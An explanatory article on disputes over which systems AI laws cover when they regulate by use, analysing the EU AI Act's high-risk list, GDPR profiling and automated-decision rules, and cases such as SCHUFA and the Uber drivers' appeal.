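# Disputes over which AI systems a law covers when it regulates by use, and how they are resolved

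## How laws regulate AI by what it is used for

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate systems according to the tasks they are used for, such as picking job applicants, scoring borrowers, helping the police or advising patients. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of them, and New York City, Colorado and California have passed narrower ones. A rule of this type, called a use-category rule, applies to AI systems that people use, or that their makers intend them to use, for listed tasks. A scope dispute is a disagreement over whether a particular system falls inside the category. Such disputes can easily arise because the categories rest on phrases like "intended purpose" and "materially influence", which people can interpret differently.

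Legislators choose this design because the same software can be harmless in one job and harmful in another. A program that sorts documents by their similarity to earlier examples is harmless when it files invoices. If a firm uses it to sort CVs, with past hires as the examples, it can deny people jobs for not resembling current staff. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the official reasoning, which is that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

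Instead of regulating by use, a law could regulate "AI" as such. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, tested existing definitions of AI against six requirements taken from European and American law and from good drafting practice. The definitions included harmless systems, missed some dangerous ones and were vague. Schuett advised defining a law's scope by the source of the risk instead: how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. Laws have since returned to how a system is made, through compute thresholds, which are set by the amount of computation used in training. Of the three options, Schuett found that only use left harmless systems alone. Schuett also thought it would miss dangerous ones, because systems in the same line of work carry different risks, though that sounds more like a complaint that the category includes too much. Schuett's confidence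 that uses could be defined precisely, because lawyers are used to defining applications, now looks optimistic.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells employers software that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter at one employer then reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications and chooses whom to interview from those.

If 400 people apply, no human reads 350 of the applications. The tool rejects nobody, though, and the recruiter makes every choice among the other 50. Because the vendor can accurately call the tool a reading aid and a rejected applicant can accurately say it ended their application, the tool is a good test of which systems a law covers.

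### Who carries the duties, and what they cost

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 3 defines both terms. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definitions with this year's changes. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but an employer that builds its own tool is both.

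An employer can also take on the provider's duties after the sale. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool or substantially modifies one. It also happens if the employer uses a system sold for a harmless purpose, such as sorting documents, for a high-risk one, such as ranking applicants.

If the Act classes the tool as high-risk, both its provider and its deployers take on additional duties. The provider's duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* page lists them, include a quality management system, technical documentation, stored logs and registration. Before selling the tool, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and affix the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys. Deployers have fewer duties. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they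 must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets fines for breaching these duties at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with sales of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with sales of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. Vendors have a reason to dispute whether a product is high-risk, because none of these duties apply if it isn't.

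The European dispute is still theoretical, because no authority can fine a company for breaching the duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the duties to that date after the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were to follow, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### Five questions at which disputes arise

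A use-category rule looks like one test but usually contains several.

1. Is it AI? The AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, named logic-based methods and expert systems alongside machine learning. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), a critique from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, objected that this turned almost all existing and future software into "AI". In the final text much of the weight rests on the word "infers". A hiring tool that learned its scoring from past hires does infer. One that adds ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, from a table that somebody typed in, probably does not.

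2. What is it for? Under the Act the answer is the intended purpose: the use that the provider means the system to have, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Use outside that purpose counts as misuse, even where anyone could have foreseen it. The vendor's own brochure is thus evidence. If it promises "candidate ranking", there is little to argue about. If it promises "document analytics" and half the customers rank candidates with it, there is a great deal.

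3. Is that use on the list? The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the hiring tool sits near the middle of its category. Disputes arise at the edges, for instance over a charity that ranks would-be volunteers.

4. How much does it affect the decision? Some laws cover a tool only if its output carries a stated weight, in wording such as "substantially replace" or "materially influence". The vendor will point to the recruiter, who makes the final choice. The applicant in 51st place will answer that no recruiter opened the file.

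5. Does an exception apply? The AI Act releases some systems on its list because their task is procedural, preparatory or corrective. The vendor could argue that scoring merely prepares the recruiter's reading.

The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* follows much the same order. It has no separate step for influence, because EU law covers influence within the exemption, and it adds a step on timing. The rules generally don't cover systems already on the market when they start to apply, unless the systems' designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

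A vendor can stay outside the law by winning on any one of the five questions, because a regulator has to win on all of them for the law to apply.

### Why fixed categories fit badly

Legal theory explains why these disputes recur by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, like a speed limit of 100 km/h, while a standard such as "drive with due care" leaves the answer to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule has to rely on some trait that usually accompanies the harm, so it eventually gives the wrong result in some cases. The speed limit catches a careful driver doing 105 on an empty road, which lawyers call over-inclusive, and misses a reckless one doing 95 in fog, which they call under-inclusive. Schuett's example of over-inclusion is a recruiting system built on simple statistics, which falls into the same category as one built on machine learning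 although it poses less risk. Under-inclusion grows with time, as new uses appear that nobody had thought to list and companies adjust their products to fall just outside the rule. Standards can adapt to each case, but nobody can be sure of the outcome until an official or a judge decides, and Schuett points out that leaving a vague term to the courts changes only who has to solve the problem. AI statutes use both, with a list of uses working as a rule and "materially influence" as a standard. A legislature that narrows an over-broad list by adding standards makes the law fit the harm more closely but leaves more to dispute.

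### Five ways to settle a dispute

| Route | Who can start it | Whether the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own assessment | The company, usually the provider | No; an authority can overrule it |
| Official guidance | The body that administers the law | No |
| Rulemaking with public comment | An agency to which the statute gives that power | Yes, unless a court strikes the rule down |
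| Court ruling | A party to an actual case, such as a fined company or a rejected applicant | Yes, on the parties; a higher court's reading also binds lower courts |
| Rewritten statute | The legislature; in the EU, the Commission must first propose it | Yes, on everyone |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the provider to judge initially whether its system has a high-risk purpose, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. A provider that thinks a listed system qualifies for the exemption must record its reasons before selling the system, register it, and give the record to an authority on request.

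The authority can then evaluate the system under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. If it finds the classification wrong, it orders the provider to comply by a set date. A provider that misses the date faces a fine. A provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules faces a fine even if it then complies on time. An honest mistake corrected on time therefore need not lead to a fine under this procedure, which gives providers in doubtful cases some reason to classify their systems as exempt and wait for the authority to object.

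Official guidance is quicker than litigation but has less legal force. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with worked examples, and the Commission published a draft for comment on 19 May. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines have somewhat more force than this suggests, because Article 80 requires national authorities to judge a disputed exemption by the Act's conditions "and the Commission guidelines", and member states must take the guidelines into account when they set penalties.

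Rulemaking changes the binding text without a new statute. In the United States, an agency typically publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and adopts a final version with the force of law. The nearest EU equivalent is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend the parts of a statute that the legislature has authorized it to change. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already there, and remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. It can also change the conditions of the exemption. However, any use it adds must fall within one of the eight areas the list already names, so the law remains under-inclusive for dangerous uses outside those areas until the legislature amends it.

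Courts can rule on which AI systems a law covers only when someone brings a case, which takes a fine, an order or an injury, and then the money and patience to litigate. In the EU, a national court that is unsure what the AI Act means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer applies in every member state. In the United States, a trial court's ruling settles the case before it, but other judges are free to disagree until an appeals court rules.

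The most thorough way to settle a dispute over scope is to amend the statute, as the EU has already done once. Besides listing high-risk uses, the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or lifts, that need an outside safety check before sale. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, the legislature conceded that the original definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and risked covering more systems than the level of danger justified. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer count as safety components. The change favoured providers, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still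 counts, whatever its provider intended. For example, software that reduces a lift's electricity use is now outside the category unless a fault in it could make the lift fall.

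## Profiling and automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU began regulating automated judgements about people before it regulated AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines profiling and restricts fully automated decisions, and later AI laws borrow both ideas. These rules have already led to court cases, unlike the AI Act's duties for listed uses. The hardest cases concern whether a decision still counts as fully automated when a person signs off on a computer's score.

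### The two definitions

Under Article 4(4), processing is profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and serves to evaluate personal aspects of a human being, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A program that predicts which lorry drivers will resign meets all three conditions. Software that predicts when a lorry will break down does not, because it evaluates a vehicle rather than a person. A payroll program that adds up overtime is automated and uses personal data, but it is not profiling because it does not evaluate anyone. A manager who reads a personnel file does evaluate someone, but the process is not automated.

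The GDPR's definition of profiling does not mention AI, so even using a spreadsheet formula can count as profiling. The definition applies whether or not a human checks the result afterwards. A company will therefore find it hard to argue that its system does not profile people. This matters because the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks does not cover any listed system that profiles people.

The GDPR permits profiling under its ordinary rules, but Article 22 is much stricter about decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human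 to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that can show that a human made the decision escapes most of these rules. Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk press "confirm" under every score.

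The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful rather than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. However, guidelines do not bind courts, and for the first five years of the GDPR the EU's highest court did not rule on how much human involvement was enough.

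### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The agency assigns each consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to calculate the probability that the consumer will, for instance, repay a loan.

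A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

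OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority sided with SCHUFA in 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the question to the CJEU in 2021, and the CJEU answered it more than five years after her complaint.

The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, creating the score is itself an automated decision, made by the credit agency. SCHUFA had a plausible argument that its scores were not decisions, since a bank is free to lend to someone with a low score. But the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

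The Court feared a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and the other refuse the loan.

The ruling closed that route for credit agencies, and plausibly for others who sell scores. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a pending Bulgarian case, would extend the test to judges who rely on experts' software.

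The ruling gives less guidance on cases where a clerk confirms an automated result. The Court addressed "solely" in a single paragraph and treated the condition as met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. Since the score itself counted as the decision, no human was involved between the data and the decision, and the Court did not need to consider how carefully the bank's staff reviewed the score.

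The court also gave no figure for "strongly", and elsewhere in the judgment it said the score played a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score meets both descriptions, but if the bank refuses 60, lawyers can argue either side.

Under this test, the legal position of a company that sells scores depends on how its customers use them, which the company may not know. SCHUFA's calculation of a score counts as a decision if a bank follows the score blindly, but not if the bank barely considers it, even though the calculation is the same. A provider has considerable control over its own position under the AI Act, because so much depends on the purpose it states.

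OQ's victory on scope meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, not that credit scoring was unlawful. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law supplies one. That court already had serious doubts when it referred the case, because the German statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what people can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used the data to reach the result, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs both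 sides' interests.

### What counts as real human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the "confirm" problem more directly in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA. Drivers from London, supported by their union, had asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain the algorithms that managed them. The court gave three rulings on the same day.

One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that humans made the final decision. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the lower court's ruling, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. The lower court accepted this as human intervention.

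The lower court had accepted two signatures as sufficient, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the people signing could have reached a different answer and had looked for one. The employees worked in Kraków and had no contact with the drivers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the appeal, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver and then decided whether to make the deactivation permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be more than "a purely symbolic act".

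The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* commentary reports that three of the four drivers were entitled to the information, but the evidence did not sufficiently show that Uber had been wrong to refuse the fourth. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, Uber then failed to comply with the ruling and had incurred €584,000 in penalty payments by October 2023.

The other two rulings covered the software that matches passengers with drivers, sets fares, calculates average ratings and estimates the probability that a driver is committing fraud. Human review was less of an issue here. The court also had to decide whether the outputs affected drivers significantly enough, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case. It granted most of the requests. It ordered the companies to disclose the factors the systems used and their relative weights,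 in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision, and found that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything.

Although the drivers succeeded, the court held that the right to an explanation exists only for solely automated decisions. It relied on the English and French versions of Article 15 because the Dutch version could be read more broadly. Metikoš argues that the English and French versions can also be read more broadly. They require information about automated decision-making "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which suggests that there may be others. The Austrian data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request concerning a decision that was not solely automated.

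Metikoš objects that an algorithm can largely determine a decision even when a person makes the final call, and that the person affected needs an explanation as much as someone subject to a fully automated decision. The SCHUFA ruling later addressed part of this objection by allowing the score itself to count as the decision. If staff consult a score but often overrule it, the person it describes still has no right to an explanation on the Amsterdam court's reading.

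### The Austrian job-seeker score

In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision. The same question arose within a single organisation in Austria, where the public employment service (AMS) developed a system that uses personal data to estimate job-seekers' labour-market prospects. Its advisers were meant to consult these estimates when deciding how to support each person.

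The data protection authority objected that the system had no adequate legal basis and made automated decisions. It conceded that the AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it argued that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could check whether staff followed them, and that an adviser might in some cases rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of the AMS.

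Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, and sent the case back for a fresh decision. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) explain the connection between the two judgments in *Automated Administrative Decisions*. On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled that the AMS's system complies with the GDPR. Eurofound lists the finding that advisers retained full authority to decide among the ruling's key points.

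That finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the banks in SCHUFA also had full authority and the CJEU paid attention to how they used it. How often advisers depart from the score would be better evidence. But advisers who nearly always agree with the score may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. To tell which, a court would have to check whether advisers noticed when the score was plainly wrong.

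A better argument for treating the AMS differently starts from the CJEU's worry that nobody would be able to explain the score to the person it affected. An agency that runs its own system can explain the score, so a court has less reason to treat the scoring itself as the "decision". The objection is that Article 22 also exists to protect people from errors and discrimination in automated processing, and those risks remain when the same agency produces the score and makes the decision.

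### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may settle some of these disputes by amending the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The changes to the AI Act are law, but those to the GDPR are still being negotiated.

Article 22 currently works as a prohibition with exceptions, and according to SCHUFA the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. The Commission proposed that the text state that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. It also proposed loosening the exception for contracts. A rejected customer can currently argue that an automated decision was not "necessary" for a contract, because an employee could have made it. That argument would fail under the proposal.

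EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to both changes. It argued that a permission with conditions is a weaker safeguard than a prohibition, and that the new contract test would greatly widen companies' discretion. The choice between a permission and a prohibition matters in doubtful cases, even if the list of permitted cases is the same, because a court that starts from a prohibition will tend to read the exceptions narrowly.

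The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Their opposition to a different amendment drew the most attention. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they opposed a narrower definition of personal data. That definition also affects which systems the profiling rules cover, because only processing of personal data can count as profiling. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Commission wanted to exclude pseudonymised data, in which a code typically replaces a person's name, from the GDPR. A company that scored people under code numbers might then have argued that it was not profiling anyone.

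The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed course on Article 22 more than once. The first compromise they received, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), reached them on 20 February and appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. By April a milder amendment was back. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the talks, explains that the new text keeps the prohibition and its exceptions and puts the looser contract test in a recital. It also mentions that the drafters had gone back to the data protection authorities' opinion.

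A recital is part of a law's preamble and guides courts without creating a rule. The recital in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would still achieve much of what the Commission wanted. A company could automate a decision even if a human could make it, but if several automated methods were equally effective, it would have to choose the least intrusive one.

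The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) press release announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl, who expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions begin only after that. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* of members of the Parliament draws on more than 1,000 amendments to this part of the package, so the text could still change substantially.

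Both the Commission's proposal and the Council's June draft keep the words "based solely on automated processing", so the "draws strongly" test and the arguments about symbolic review would remain. If a company lost those arguments, the change would let more of its automated decisions qualify for the contract exception.

Another part of the package could make these arguments harder to start. The Uber and Ola drivers learned how the algorithms treated them by requesting their own data. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse such a request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer could easily accuse a worker preparing a labour dispute of this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken the data rights of every worker in the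 EU. The Council's June draft would protect workers better, since the company would have to show abusive intent.

### The hiring tool under the GDPR

The hiring tool that scores 400 applicants is clearly profiling them, because it processes their applications automatically to predict how well they would do the job. The crude version that scores from a typed-in table probably profiles them too, although it is probably not AI.

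Nobody reads the applications of the 350 people with the lowest scores, so the decision to reject them is almost certainly automated under Article 22. A low score ends their application every time, which is more than the "almost all cases" that sufficed in SCHUFA. The GDPR's preamble also gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision. The vendor could reply that a human chose to stop reading at 50, but SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22 even though banks chose which scores were too low for a loan.

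For the 50 whose applications the recruiter reads, a human probably makes the decision, unless the recruiter just invites the ten highest scorers.

The vendor may still avoid responsibility, because the GDPR places these duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA was itself a controller. A vendor that only runs the software on the employer's instructions usually is not, and the employer is then responsible for the scores as well as the rejections.

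The employer could stay outside Article 22 by having the recruiter read every application and treat the scores as one input. At five minutes each, that would take 33 hours instead of about four, and the employer presumably bought the tool to save that time. Opening the bottom 350 files for a few seconds each would be faster, but it would closely resemble the review by Uber's risk team, so it might not keep the decisions outside Article 22.

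If the employer keeps the cut-off, it needs an exception, most likely that the selection is necessary for entering into an employment contract. Today a rejected applicant can argue that it was unnecessary because a recruiter could have read the file. Under the recital in the Council's June draft, that argument would no longer be enough. The employer would still have to show that it needed to reduce the number of applicants in order to hire, and to give anyone who contested a rejection access to a human who could reverse it.

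## The EU list of high-risk uses

The AI Act's heaviest duties, short of its outright bans, depend on what a system is for, whereas much under the GDPR depends on how an organisation reaches its decision. Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if it affects the safety of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has an intended purpose on the high-risk list in Annex III. Article 6 applies only to AI systems, so a company can begin by arguing that its software is not one.

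### Is it an AI system?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as forecasts, text, advice or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Inference is the main limit on what the definition covers, because all software runs on machines, nearly all of it influences something, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and gives machine learning as an example of what counts.

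It is hard to tell whether the definition covers simple statistical methods. Logistic regression, for example, uses a bank's past loans to work out how much weight to give income or missed payments when estimating whether a new borrower will repay. No person chooses the weights, so the method appears to infer. However, in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission excluded some established optimisation methods, including linear and logistic regression. It accepted that such models can infer, but considered that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

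That reasoning fits the statute poorly, because the definition depends on whether a system infers, and the Commission conceded that these systems do. The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds. Spreadsheets have offered regression for decades, and an Act that covered every regression would revive the 2021 complaint that the definition covered almost all software. A regression with ten weights is also easy to read, so there is less reason to worry that its results can't be explained.

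The exclusion matters a great deal in lending, where banks have long built their scorecards with logistic regression. If one bank used logistic regression and another used a neural network, they could refuse the same applicant for the same reasons, but only the second bank would have a high-risk system. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, opposed the exclusion in 2026, arguing that regression models can still significantly affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, refers readers to the earlier guidelines for the definition of AI.

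### Safety components of products

The product route applies to goods covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, if they need an outside check before sale. An AI system in one of these products is a safety component if it is meant to keep people or property safe, or if its failure would endanger them.

The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household gas appliances. Software that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Software that plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only make the house cold or raise the bill. The provider largely controls the result of the purpose test because it writes the product's documentation, but it has less control over the failure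 test, which depends on how the product is built.

The amendment of July 2026 excluded systems that serve only efficiency or convenience, as well as products that need an outside check solely because of other risks, such as radio interference. The new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves it unclear whether the law covers systems whose failure would endanger only property. The definition in Article 3 still includes components whose failure endangers property. But Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of things like optimisation, and Article 6(1b) brings back only those whose failure would endanger "health and safety". Suppose software adjusts an unstaffed industrial boiler for efficiency, and a fault could ruin the boiler without hurting anyone. The manufacturer can cite Article 6(1a), and an authority can reply that an aspect whose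 failure destroys property is not "non-safety related".

The amendment went further for machinery. It moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of Annex I, which exempts AI in machines from most of the Act's direct high-risk duties, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission must instead write the relevant safety requirements into machinery law. Disputes about which machines count will continue, but under a law manufacturers already know.

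Makers of AI-enabled products gained most from the narrower term. Businesses had lobbied over the same package, but the demand reported in IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* was for a two-year pause in enforcement. More than 110 EU-based companies were among those seeking it.

The Commission had already consulted the public in June and July 2025 on which components count as safety components. Its questionnaire, which listed types of component to choose from, appears in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), a submission by Homo Digitalis, a small Greek digital rights group. The 2026 draft repeats most of that list almost word for word. Components that detect danger, prevent harm or limit its consequences count as having a safety function, but those that only optimise performance do not. The questionnaire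 also listed components "critical for the core functionality of the product", whether or not they concerned safety, but the Commission left this broader option out of the draft's examples.

The Commission chose the wider reading of the outside check, by contrast. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official technical standards. The manufacturer could argue that nobody "required" an outside check, so its AI component cannot be high-risk. The Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines because it would let a company choose its own risk class by choosing a procedure. Osborne Clarke warned clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this reading captures more products than businesses may have assumed.

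The Commission's best support is a recital in the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation, which adopts the same reading for toys. Manufacturers of products whose laws have no such recital can still cite the plain meaning of "required".

### The eight areas

Most disputes about everyday software concern Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. The table gives an example from each area and a similar use that the list leaves out.

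| Area | A listed use | A nearby use that is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Finding a wanted person's face in a crowd | Confirming that a traveller matches their passport photo |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity | Billing water customers |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Drafting a lesson plan |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Adding up overtime pay |
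| Essential services | Pricing life or health insurance | Pricing car insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is | Forecasting which streets will have burglaries, without assessing individuals |
| Migration and borders | Assessing whether a visa applicant poses a risk | Checking whether a passport is genuine |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge research the law | Removing names from published judgments |

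The list is exhaustive. The European Commission explains in the draft that a system operating in one of the areas is high-risk only if it serves a use that the list names. For example, an insurer might use the same customer data and the same type of model to price health and car insurance, but only the health model would be on the list. An authority that considers the car model just as dangerous cannot add it by analogy, because adding it requires an amendment to the list.

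Human review does not take a system off the list, although it can keep a decision from falling under Article 22 of the GDPR. For Annex III, the Commission considers only the intended purpose, and having a person check the output does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can help a provider show that a system's task is minor enough for an exemption, but adding a reviewer is not enough. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if oversight alone made a system exempt.

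A provider can't get around the list by dividing a product into modules. If several modules together serve a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. It applies the same approach to AI agents that act in sequence. A module is excluded only if it is "genuinely separable" and its outputs do not materially influence the decision, and lawyers can dispute the meaning of both conditions.

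### Lending to people who run businesses

Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. The distinction is harder to apply when the borrower is a sole trader, who runs a business without setting up a company. The owner and the business are legally one person, who owes the business's debts.

The draft guidelines contain three statements about assessing the creditworthiness of business owners that are hard to reconcile. The European Commission first explains that sole traders and other self-employed people are natural persons, even in their commercial activity. It then says that a system scoring the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data". Finally, it concludes that a lender's assessment of an owner's own creditworthiness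 to back a loan to a company is also outside the list, because the company is the main beneficiary of the loan.

A baker who trades under her own name might apply for a €20,000 loan to buy an oven. Under the Commission's general statement, she is a natural person, so software that scores her for the loan is high-risk. Under its first example, the software is not high-risk if it uses only the bakery's sales and invoices. But in either case, the lender can pursue her personal savings if she cannot repay.

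Suppose she forms a company that applies for the loan, and she guarantees the loan personally. The software reads her own bank statements. The Commission's example keeps this tool off the list even though it evaluates her personal finances. Just before the example, the Commission explains that a company-scoring tool stays off the list as long as nobody intends it to evaluate the personal finances of natural persons.

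The three statements use three different tests: the borrower's legal status, the type of data, and the identity of the beneficiary. Only legal status has clear support in the statute, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of a natural person and mentions neither the source of the data nor who gets the money. A court could reasonably disregard the other two tests. The Commission may have wanted to keep ordinary business lending out of the high-risk category. That is a sensible aim, but the exclusion would be easier to defend as an amendment to the law than as an interpretation of it.

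### Matching faces

The list can cover one face-matching system and not another that runs on the same algorithm. A one-to-one system, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner, compares a face with a single stored image to check that the person is who they claim to be. Annex III excludes such verification if its sole purpose is to confirm identity. A one-to-many system, such as a shop camera that checks every customer against images of known shoplifters, compares a face with a database to find out who the person is.

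One-to-many matching is not automatically high-risk, though. The entry covers "remote" biometric identification, which Article 3 defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. An office gate that compares an employee's face with 500 stored faces does one-to-many matching. But if the employee walks up and looks into the lens to get in, the employer can argue that the employee was actively involved. That argument is weaker if the camera recognises staff as they cross the lobby, with only a notice on the wall to inform them.

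Fraud checks by banks are harder to classify. A new customer takes a selfie, and the bank compares it with the photo on her identity card, which is one-to-one verification. The bank then searches for the same face among accounts it has closed for fraud. The customer may not know about this search. The bank can argue that she was actively involved because she took the selfie. She can reply that she took it to prove who she was and had no part in the identification, and that a system with this extra function no longer has verification as its sole purpose. The definition does not specify which act the person has to be involved in.

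### Checks for money laundering

Banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicions to the authorities. The software that does this evaluates people in order to detect crime, but the law-enforcement entries in Annex III cover systems intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, or by EU bodies that support them.

An AI system that a bank uses to monitor its own customers probably falls outside the law-enforcement category. The European Commission reads "on behalf of" as covering private firms to which a public authority outsources its activities, and a bank that performs its own legal duty has not taken over a task from the police. If the police hired a contractor to search payment records for suspects, the category would cover the contractor's software.

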